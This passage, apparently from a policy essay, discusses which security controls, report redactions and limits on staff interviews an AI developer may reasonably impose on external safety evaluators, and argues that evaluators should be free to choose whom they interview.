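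Security concerns justify many controls on how evaluators work. A developer can reasonably insist on background checks, company laptops, activity logs and a ban on taking files out of the building. It can also limit evaluators to systems relevant to their questions and delay publication of a weakness for a fixed period to allow time for repairs. Most of these controls are easier to enforce on the developer's premises, so a developer worried about leaks has a reason to prefer embedded evaluators to remote ones with the same access.

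Protecting trade secrets justifies removing technical details from a public report, but not hiding that something was removed or cutting a conclusion that could stand without those details. For example, a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to train a model from reading that "the company's safeguards failed this test."

Restrictions on talking to staff are harder to judge. Employees may reveal secrets unrelated to safety, and a company has some reason to want a record of who said what. But a list of approved interviewees lets management choose the witnesses, and an employee with a complaint may not want to ask management for permission to make it. A developer could instead protect its secrets with confidentiality agreements and a list of forbidden subjects, and let evaluators choose whom they talk to.
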